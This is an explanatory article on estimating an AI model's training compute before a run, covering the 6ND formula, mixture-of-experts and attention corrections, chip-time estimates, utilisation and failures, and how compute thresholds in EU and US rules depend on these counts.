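# Estimating an AI model's training compute before training, and tying precautions to the estimate

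## What training compute is and why anyone wants the figure in advance

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Nearly all of them are multiplications and additions, and the largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26. The total depends mainly on the model's size and how much data it processes during training. The developer chooses both before training starts, so it can estimate the planned total in advance.

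Some laws and company safety policies attach duties to training compute. A developer whose training run exceeds a set amount of compute has to report the run, secure the model or test it more carefully. How well such rules can work depends on how accurately developers can forecast a run's compute, what the count includes, and whether high compute is a good reason for caution.

### What happens during training

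A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters. Before training, they are more or less random, and so is the model's output. The training data is mostly text, which software splits into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word.

Training then repeats three steps, typically on a batch of many thousands or millions of tokens at a time. In the forward pass, the computer runs text through the model's parameters and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. It then calculates the loss, which measures how poorly these probabilities predicted the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, the computer works backward through the model's layers and calculates how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. In the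 update, it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Each step takes a fairly predictable amount of computation. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, explains that the computer has to do two calculations at each layer. It works out how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass. The update happens once per batch and adds so little computation that estimators usually leave it out.

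The sum is six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that means 60 billion operations for each token, and 1.2 × 10^22 for a run over 200 billion tokens. (Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their parameters on any one token. For those, only the active parameters enter the sum.)

Two training runs of the same size use the same number of operations, even if one produces a much better model. This lets a developer calculate the figure before training, but it also makes the figure alone weak evidence of what the finished model can do.

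### A count and a speed

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Writers often confuse the two because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike and people use both for either meaning.

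Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of recent years, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that developers often use for training. At that speed, it would perform 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Older papers use this amount as a unit, the petaflop/s-day, and often round it to 10^20 FLOP. No chip sustains its peak speed for a whole training run, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that goes into useful training work is called utilisation. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's method notes for its model database.

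A rule written in chip-days rather than operations would go out of date with every new generation of hardware, because chips keep getting faster. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, which took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. At 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation would do the same number of operations in about 234 chip-days, roughly a tenth of the V100's total.

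### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train a large model in stages. Pre-training is the big first run, in which the model gets better at predicting text and picks up most of its general abilities. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, some process scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

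Both stages use compute, and so do the many smaller experiments that come before a final run and never become part of a product. Published figures usually exclude these experiments. For example, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it was counting only the final training run. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A training compute figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which stages it covers.

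### How large the numbers are

The amounts 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP come up often in discussions of training compute. For each, the table gives a model size and the chip time needed to train it. These figures are based on 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s running at 40% utilisation.

| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Chip time | One way to finish the run |
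| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | 2,900 chip-days | 1,000 chips for 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 290,000 chip-days | 10,000 chips for 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 2.9 million chip-days | 100,000 chips for 29 days |

The chip times follow from the operation count and the assumed chip speed. The model sizes are much rougher estimates, because a developer can use the same compute to train a smaller model on more data. With 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, a run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model of about 130 billion parameters, less than half the size in the table. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, ten times the compute increases both by a factor of about 3.2.

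People have compared models by training compute since 2018, when OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". It named three drivers of AI progress (better algorithms, data and compute) and focused on compute because it was the only one that was easy to measure. It defined the quantity as the number of operations used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre. It estimated that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and that AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind published in 2017, took 300,000 times as much, or roughly 1.5 × 10^23. OpenAI estimated that training compute doubled every 3.4 months over that period.

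Growth since then has been slower but still fast. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% confidence range of four to six), which means it doubles roughly every five months. In one of Epoch AI's datasets, 11 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and 81 did by 2024. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, is among the early models that Epoch AI places above 10^25 FLOP. By the end of 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs of that size in a month, as Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

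Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the table's assumptions, a run of that size would occupy 100,000 chips for almost five months. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question from September 2025, already listed Grok 4 as the largest. Another year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

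Part of the explanation may be that larger runs have taken place and outsiders can't see them. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, went through a timeline of leading models and found no figure from a developer for any of them, and not even a rough outside estimate for nearly all of those from the past year. It may also be that some leading developers don't need such large runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases much less. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, added that, according to a later clarification, the figure includes post-training. Because the disclosure covers only most of the models, Anthropic's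 largest could well be exceptions.

### Who needs the figure before the run

The developer is the first to need the figure, for business reasons. A run of 10^26 FLOP ties up tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the company can't use those chips to serve customers or try out other ideas until the run ends. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure, for all purposes, at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. So developers experiment at small scale before they commit to a big run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

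Companies also schedule these runs in advance. For example, 机器之心 reported that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

A regulator wants the figure for a different reason. Planned compute is one of the few facts about a model that a regulator could have before the model exists. The direct way to find out whether a model is dangerous is to test it, but by the time there is a finished model to test, its parameters are already on the developer's machines, where a thief could copy them, and the developer's staff may already be using it. The public release comes later still. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's December disclosures covered three models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released, and the strongest of them was already in use inside the company.

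A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. California and New York, for example, both use 10^26 FLOP in their frontier AI laws. A compute-indexed precaution is a safety, security or reporting measure whose trigger or strictness depends on training compute. It can take full effect at a threshold or tighten gradually, for example by requiring stronger protection against theft for each tenfold increase in planned compute.

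Compute is an input, however, and doesn't directly measure danger. Nobody can tell from a count of 10^26 FLOP whether a model will be able to write malware or will follow its instructions. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, distinguishes two sources of AI progress, compute and "know-how", meaning better ways to design and train models. The count leaves out know-how, so two developers who use the same number of operations can end up with very different models.

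The developer knows its own model, data and chips, but outsiders often know none of these. Epoch AI had to base its estimate for GPT-4 on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, and it allows for estimates of that kind to be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction. If such an estimate were 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. A regulator who wants a usable figure before training starts will therefore have to get it from the developer.

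## Estimating compute from the architecture and the amount of data

With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the rule of six operations per parameter per token becomes

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this formula to compare language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers still use it for much larger ones: *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) has it unchanged.

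For a large model that uses all its parameters on every token and trains on fairly short passages, the formula is accurate to within several per cent. For newer designs the error can be much larger, depending on which parameters are counted in N and how long the passages are.

### Where the six comes from

A language model consists mostly of grids of parameters called weight matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers representing a token into another list. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, one for each connection between an input and an output. To get each output, the computer multiplies every input by the parameter on its connection and adds the product to a running total, so the two outputs take six multiplications and six additions. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to process one token.

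The backward pass starts at the two outputs. For each one, the computer already has a number, called the output error, for how much the loss would change if that output changed slightly. It uses the output errors in two calculations. To find how to change a parameter, it multiplies the input on that connection by the output error and adds the result to a total for the batch. To find the errors for the previous layer, it multiplies each output error by the parameter on the connection and adds up the products for each input. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

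With W for the matrix, x for the inputs, y for the outputs, g for the output errors and ᵀ for turning a matrix on its side, the count looks like this:

| Calculation | Formula | Operations in the six-parameter layer | Operations per token in the whole model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs (forward) | y = Wx | 12 | 2N |
| Changes to the parameters (backward) | gxᵀ | 12 | 2N |
| Errors for the layer before (backward) | Wᵀg | 12 | 2N |

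The total is 6N per token, and 6ND for D tokens. The backward pass doesn't take exactly twice as much compute as the forward pass. Epoch AI points out that the first layer can skip calculating gradients for an earlier layer, and that small batches make parameter updates frequent enough to add noticeable compute. Neither makes much difference in a large language model, which has dozens of layers and batches of millions of tokens.

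Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers usually count them as two. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), for example, gives its models' compute in multiply-accumulates per token, and reading such a figure as FLOP gives half the correct number. An estimate has to count two operations to be consistent with a chip's stated speed.

The other convention is whether to count work that the chips do twice. The backward pass needs the inputs x from the forward pass, but storing them for every layer takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some of them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, explains in its 2023 guide *Transformer Math 101* that this can add as much as one full extra forward pass. The chips would then perform as many as 8ND operations, a third more than the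 formula gives. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to leave out this recomputation.

### Total and active parameters

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. It has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

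This is nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk and its developer has extra duties.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters that are active for a given token. Many of the model's layers contain a large number of alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The other experts require no computation for that token in the forward pass. Since they produce no output, they have no output error to propagate in the backward pass either.

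DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using only the active parameters for N, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all the parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times as much and six times the threshold.

The gap between total and active parameters has stayed about as wide or grown in newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of six models that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in November 2026 with their training data and logs. The largest activates 23.6 billion of its 379 billion parameters.

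| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND, active | 6ND, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
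| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

All three mixture-of-experts models fall below 10^25 on the correct count and above it on the wrong one. The wrong count also reverses the ranking. It makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro look like a run eight times the size of Llama's, when it took about a quarter as many operations. (The figures leave out post-training, and for K2-Horizon also a later stage of training on longer passages.)

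### Embedding parameters

Even in a dense model, some parameters aren't used in any arithmetic. A language model begins with an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The computer finds the right row and copies it, so Epoch AI counts no operations for this step. The output projection, at the end of the model, turns the final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is usually as big as the embedding table, but it requires a full matrix multiplication. The right N for 6ND therefore excludes the embedding table and includes the output projection.

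Published parameter counts often follow a different rule. Kaplan and colleagues left out all the vocabulary parameters, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study included all of them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the two studies differed in this way and that both used the factor of six.

*K2-Horizon* lists the parameters of its 7B model as 9.0 billion in total and 6.9 billion without the vocabulary. Adding only the output projection back to the smaller count gives 8.0 billion, the right count for estimating operations. The total overstates the operations by 13%, and the count without the vocabulary understates them by 13%. In models that use one matrix for both the input embedding and the output projection, the total is the right count.

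In very large dense models, the vocabulary is such a small share of the parameters that whether to count it hardly matters. It matters more in sparse models, which have fewer active parameters but the same size vocabulary. For K2-Horizon's largest model, the output projection adds 6.5% to the active count in the table above. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives its model's active count as 3.31 billion without the input table, which is the figure to use for compute, and 3.75 billion with it.

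Some recent designs put far more parameters into look-up tables. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a model with 69 billion parameters, of which 31.4 billion belong to an embedding for short sequences of tokens. Only 3.8 billion parameters are active per token. The total parameter count of such a model is almost useless for estimating its training compute.

### Attention and long passages

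The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use attention at each layer. The computer compares each token with every earlier token in the same passage, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to how well they match. Both operations multiply numbers from one token by numbers from another, without using any parameters, so N does not account for them.

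The amount of work depends on the number of layers L, the width d (how many numbers represent a token inside the model) and the context length n (how many tokens the model processes together). One comparison takes d multiplications and d additions, and the mixing takes as many again, which makes 4d operations per earlier token at each layer. On average a token has n/2 tokens before it, so attention adds about 2Lnd operations per token. Kaplan and colleagues include exactly this term:

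forward pass per token ≈ 2N + 2Lnd

Epoch AI's layer formulas and *Mixture of Wide Experts* have a term twice as large because they count every token as if the full context came before it. The larger figure fits software that computes the comparisons with later tokens and then discards them.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At a context length of 8,192 tokens, the attention term is

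2 × 126 × 8,192 × 16,384 ≈ 3.4 × 10^10

operations per token, against 8.1 × 10^11 for 2N, so it adds about 4%. At 131,072 tokens, which developers write as "128k" because k stands for 1,024 here, the term is 16 times as large and adds 67%. Attention then makes up 40% of the whole forward pass. The backward pass costs about twice the forward pass for attention too, so the same percentages hold for training as a whole.

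In the standard transformer that Kaplan and colleagues studied, each layer has about 12d² parameters, so N ≈ 12Ld². Dividing 2Lnd by 2N therefore gives about n/(12d). The number of layers cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the context length n and the width d. The two quantities are equal when n = 12d, which for Llama is about 197,000 tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term for models wider than n/12. This condition is loose, because attention accounts for half the forward-pass compute of a model right at the limit. Dropping the term made little difference in their work because they trained mostly on passages of 1,024 tokens, where n/12 is only 85, and nearly all their models were much wider.

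Developers now train on far longer passages, though only for part of a run. *K2-Horizon* gives the context length and number of tokens for each stage, so we can calculate how much compute attention adds to a complete run. After pre-training, the developers used more selective data and increased the context length in steps, in a stage they call mid-training. The table applies Kaplan and colleagues' attention term to the largest model, which has 61 layers and a width of 6,144.

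| Stage | Context length | Tokens | 6ND | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 8,192 | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Mid-training, stage 1 | 32,768 | 1.09 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^22 |
| Mid-training, stage 2 | 131,072 | 0.50 trillion | 7.1 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Mid-training, stages 3 and 4 | 524,288 | 0.32 trillion | 4.5 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

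The last row covers less than 2% of the tokens, but its attention takes more compute than attention in the whole pre-training run. Across all rows, 6ND gives 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and attention adds 8.8 × 10^23, or 37%. Including the output projection brings the total to about 3.4 × 10^24, 43% above the 6ND estimate.

The attention figures are somewhat high if many of the passages contain several short documents packed together. Developers can block attention between such documents, as DeepSeek did for V4, and software can then skip comparing tokens from different documents.

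Newer forms of attention also make the term smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compares each token with the 128 most recent tokens and with compressed entries that stand for groups of older ones. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a context of a million tokens, the model needs 27% as many operations per token as the company's earlier V3.2, with operations weighted by number format. Kaplan and colleagues' term doesn't apply to a design like this, so an estimator has to count the comparisons layer by layer.

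The effort is worthwhile for this model because 6ND puts its pre-training at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek started training at 4,096 tokens of context. At that length, about half of the 61 layers compare each token with some 640 entries on average, and the rest with about 144. The model has 128 attention heads that handle 512 numbers each, so each entry takes around 260,000 operations. Attention therefore adds roughly 6 × 10^9 operations per token, or 6% of 2N, which raises the estimate to about 1.03 × 10^25. The later stages, with contexts of up to a million tokens, would raise it further. DeepSeek rounds its published sizes, and the 49 billion may include the input embedding, so the true figure for pre-training could still be slightly under 10^25, and 6ND alone cannot show which side of the threshold the model falls on.

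### Repeated data and models that don't process text

D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats each time, because the computer does the same work on a sentence whether or not the model has seen it before. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a language model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens 164 times over. D is therefore 10 trillion, and 6ND gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as D would give only 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a language model is general-purpose, so this model would wrongly seem to fall below the threshold.

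D also depends on how the software splits the text into tokens, not just on the amount of text. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, a quarter the size of the others', so it needs more tokens for the same text. Its developers gave it a context of 40k tokens at a stage where the larger models had 32k, so that it could fit the same documents.

An image model's parameter count can be a poor guide to the number of operations it performs. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, slides a small filter across the picture and uses the same parameters at every position. Epoch AI recommends counting two operations per connection rather than per parameter. In a text model the two counts are nearly the same, since each parameter is normally used in one multiplication per token.

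Suppose a layer has 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 numbers, for a total of 2,000 parameters, and applies them at 200 × 200 positions in an image. Each parameter is used in 40,000 multiplications per image, so the forward pass takes 1.6 × 10^8 operations instead of the 4,000 that the formula 2N gives.

Counts like this are easy to get wrong by hand. The layer comes from a worked example by Epoch AI, which calculates about 10^12 operations for it. The example's formula uses the image's dimensions instead of the filter's, although the table in the same guide is correct. The error makes the operation count 6,400 times too high for this layer and about 700 times too high for the whole run. Where the architecture is complicated or details are missing, estimators often work from chip time instead, as the Commission did for the one image model among its examples.

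### The Commission's formula and its footnote

The Commission's guidelines offer two versions of the architecture-based method. The general version multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a full pass, forward and backward. It covers every case above, including mixture-of-experts models and long contexts, as long as the developer counts the operations actually performed. The short version is 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters, which the Commission offers only for "some dense" large language models. DeepSeek-V3 isn't dense, so the general version applies and gives close to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Applying 6PD to it because the definition mentions total parameters would misread the guidelines and give 6.0 × 10^25.

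According to a footnote, a dense model is large enough for the short version if its parameter count is well above a twelfth of the context length. This is supposed to ensure that the attention work is negligible, and the Commission cites Kaplan and colleagues for support. But their condition compares a twelfth of the context length with the model's width, not its parameter count.

The two conditions give very different results. The table compares them for Llama 3.1 405B and for K2-Horizon's 7B model, which has 36 layers and a width of 4,096.

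| Model | Context length | One twelfth of the context | Parameters | Width | Attention adds to 2N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | 683 | 405 billion | 16,384 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 131,072 | 10,923 | 405 billion | 16,384 | 67% |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 8,192 | 683 | 9.0 billion | 4,096 | 17% |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 131,072 | 10,923 | 9.0 billion | 4,096 | 278% |

Every row passes the footnote's test by a factor of at least 800,000, yet in the last row attention takes nearly three times as much computation as the parameters do. A model with a billion parameters would fail the test only with a context of more than 12 billion tokens, so in practice the test excludes nothing. The most likely explanation is a copying error in the condition, with "parameters" written where Kaplan and colleagues have the width.

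The slip may do little harm, because the guidelines also ask for estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A developer whose attention work exceeds that margin can't rely on 6PD, even if the footnote allows it. For a standard transformer, n/(12d) reaches 30% when the context is 3.6 times the width, which is about 59,000 tokens for Llama and 15,000 for the K2-Horizon 7B model. The margin applies to the average over the run, so a short stage of training on long passages won't necessarily push the run past it.

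For K2-Horizon's largest model, the full count of training compute was 43% above 6ND, even though stages with context lengths beyond 8,192 tokens made up only 11% of training. The error had no legal effect because the run was far below 10^25. But a developer with a 6ND estimate of 8 × 10^24 and a similar schedule would exceed that threshold.

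## Estimating compute from chips and running time, and checking a developer's figure

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, without knowing anything about the model's design:

C = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

This formula gives the earlier estimate that 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation take about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. The European Commission accepts this method as well as counting operations. The Commission lets developers use expected values for all four factors, so they can apply the formula before a run. If the number of chips changes partway through, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

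### What a developer knows before the run

The number of chips comes from a reservation or from the developer's own cluster, but training may not use every chip installed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes racks of 72 chips, of which the company used 64 for training and kept the rest as spares for less urgent work. Its open-weight model, Beam, trained on 6,144 chips in racks that held 6,912, so counting every chip in the racks would give a figure 12.5% too high.

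Running time is less straightforward because the developer may have calculated it from the operation count. If the developer divides 6ND by its cluster's expected speed and gets 60 days, putting 60 days into the hardware formula gives 6ND back. Comparing the two estimates is a check only if the running time comes from another source, such as the dates in a rental contract.

Peak speed is on the chip's specification sheet, and a developer can measure utilisation with a short test. NVIDIA publishes one for Llama 3.1 405B that runs 50 training steps in about 16 minutes. In its example, each step processes 252 passages of 8,192 tokens in 12.8 seconds, which is 161,280 tokens per second, or 72 days per trillion tokens. Utilisation is the number of operations in a step divided by the product of the step time, the number of chips and the peak speed. A 16-minute test can't show how often the cluster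 will break down over two months.

Even without a utilisation figure, the formula gives an upper limit on compute, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. At 100%, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million H100-hours in the usual 16-bit format. A developer that has booked 2 million H100-hours can't reach the threshold in that format.

### Which peak, and which operations

The H100's peak is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 × 10^12 in FP8, an 8-bit format. Specification sheets also list "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high but apply only if half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Ordinary training doesn't have this pattern. The H100's sparse 16-bit peak is the same as its ordinary FP8 peak, so the two are easy to confuse, and using that figure for an ordinary 16-bit run doubles the estimate.

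A utilisation percentage can only be used with the peak it refers to. In tests for NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), H100s training DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 reached 368 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, which is 37% of the 16-bit peak or 19% of the 8-bit peak. Multiplying either percentage by the other peak makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of two.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained small models on 128 H100s, reports the chips' 16-bit speed as a percentage of two different maximums. The chips averaged 558 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 56% of the theoretical peak and 70% of the highest achievable speed given in an engineering handbook. Multiplying the theoretical peak by 70% would make the compute estimate about a quarter too high.

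Recomputation, which repeats work to save memory, can also distort the result. Most developers leave it out of their utilisation figures. If chips repeat the whole forward pass, utilisation that is 40% of peak without the repeated work is 53% with it. Meta avoided recomputation at a context length of 8,192 tokens. Reflection AI avoided it in pre-training but later recomputed everything during reinforcement learning on long contexts.

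### Time lost to failures

Utilisation figures usually describe a cluster while it is running. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) therefore divides a run's operations by both utilisation and goodput to get the hardware time the run uses. Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent on training that counts towards the finished model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B, shows why goodput matters. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, and in one 54-day period it stopped 466 times, or about once every three hours. Only 47 stops were planned, and Meta attributed about 78% of the others to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The chips exchange results at every training step, so a single faulty chip can halt the rest. Even so, automatic recovery kept useful training time above 90%. While the job was running, utilisation was 43% on 8,192 chips,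 41% on 16,384, and 38% when Meta increased the context length to 131,072 tokens.

Reflection AI lost more time when pre-training Beam, which occupied its cluster for 21.9 days with a goodput of 77%. The cluster did other work for 1.7 of those days, and the job recovered from interruptions 103 times. A typical recovery took about ten minutes to reach the next training step, but the chips took around half an hour to return to 90% of their normal speed. These slow restarts reduced average utilisation from 21% to 18%. Goodput rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run, after the company fixed several problems at once.

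Idle time varies more widely across other runs. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta's earlier OPT-175B should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilisation but took about 57. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that kept 9,600 chips training for 97% of a three-month period. An estimate that ignored idle time would be 3% too high for ByteDance and more than twice the true figure for OPT-175B.

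### Recent utilisation figures

All the percentages in this table use the 16-bit peak and leave out time when the job was stopped.

| Run or test | Chips | Utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| ByteDance, 175-billion-parameter model | 12,288 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% |
| NVIDIA's test of DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100s | 37% |
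| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 GB300s | 18% |

Beam's utilization is far below the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. This may be partly because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. These models do little arithmetic per token relative to the data they move between chips. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of running time for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model.

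The design can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Newer chips are harder to use fully, because their arithmetic is so fast that other steps limit their speed. Still, in NVIDIA's tests, GB300s reached 1,233 × 10^12 FLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3, 2.6 times what Reflection AI achieved on Beam when its cluster was running steadily. NVIDIA used only 256 chips, forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts, and trained in an 8-bit format. The format probably accounts for only a small part of the gap, because it raised speed by 22% on the similar GB200. A chip maker's benchmark is therefore a poor forecast of utilisation in a real run.

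Utilisation also changes within a run. When Reflection AI trained Beam on longer passages, utilisation fell to 13.7% at a context length of 32k tokens and 7.7% at 512k. Part of this drop is probably due to the counting method, which leaves out attention. Attention was only about 2% of the computation in pre-training, but its share grows as passages get longer.

The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples, which is more than Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 or Beam achieved. In one example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, each with a peak of about 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, that comes to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the 10^23 that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. At 35%, it would be 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below that threshold.

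### Comparing the two methods on real models

Meta states that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. (The 39.3 million hours that it also gives cover two smaller models as well.) At full speed, that many hours would produce

(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Calculating from the model's size and data gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the estimate from chips and running time if overall utilisation, including idle time, was 35%.

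DeepSeek (2024) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit peak but slower connections between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million of these hours, which is the number to compare with an operation count for the pre-training data. The total excludes earlier research and experiments.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Beam |
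| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.664 million (H800) | 3.23 million (GB300) |
| 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | 989 × 10^12 | 989 × 10^12 | 2,250 × 10^12 |
| FLOP at full speed | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Operation count (6ND) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Utilisation that makes the methods agree | 35% | 35% | 13% |
| Estimate at 40% with no idle time | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

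An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation and no idle time would overestimate the training compute of Llama and DeepSeek-V3 by about 15%. For Beam, the same assumptions would give three times the operation count, wrongly putting the run above the EU's threshold.

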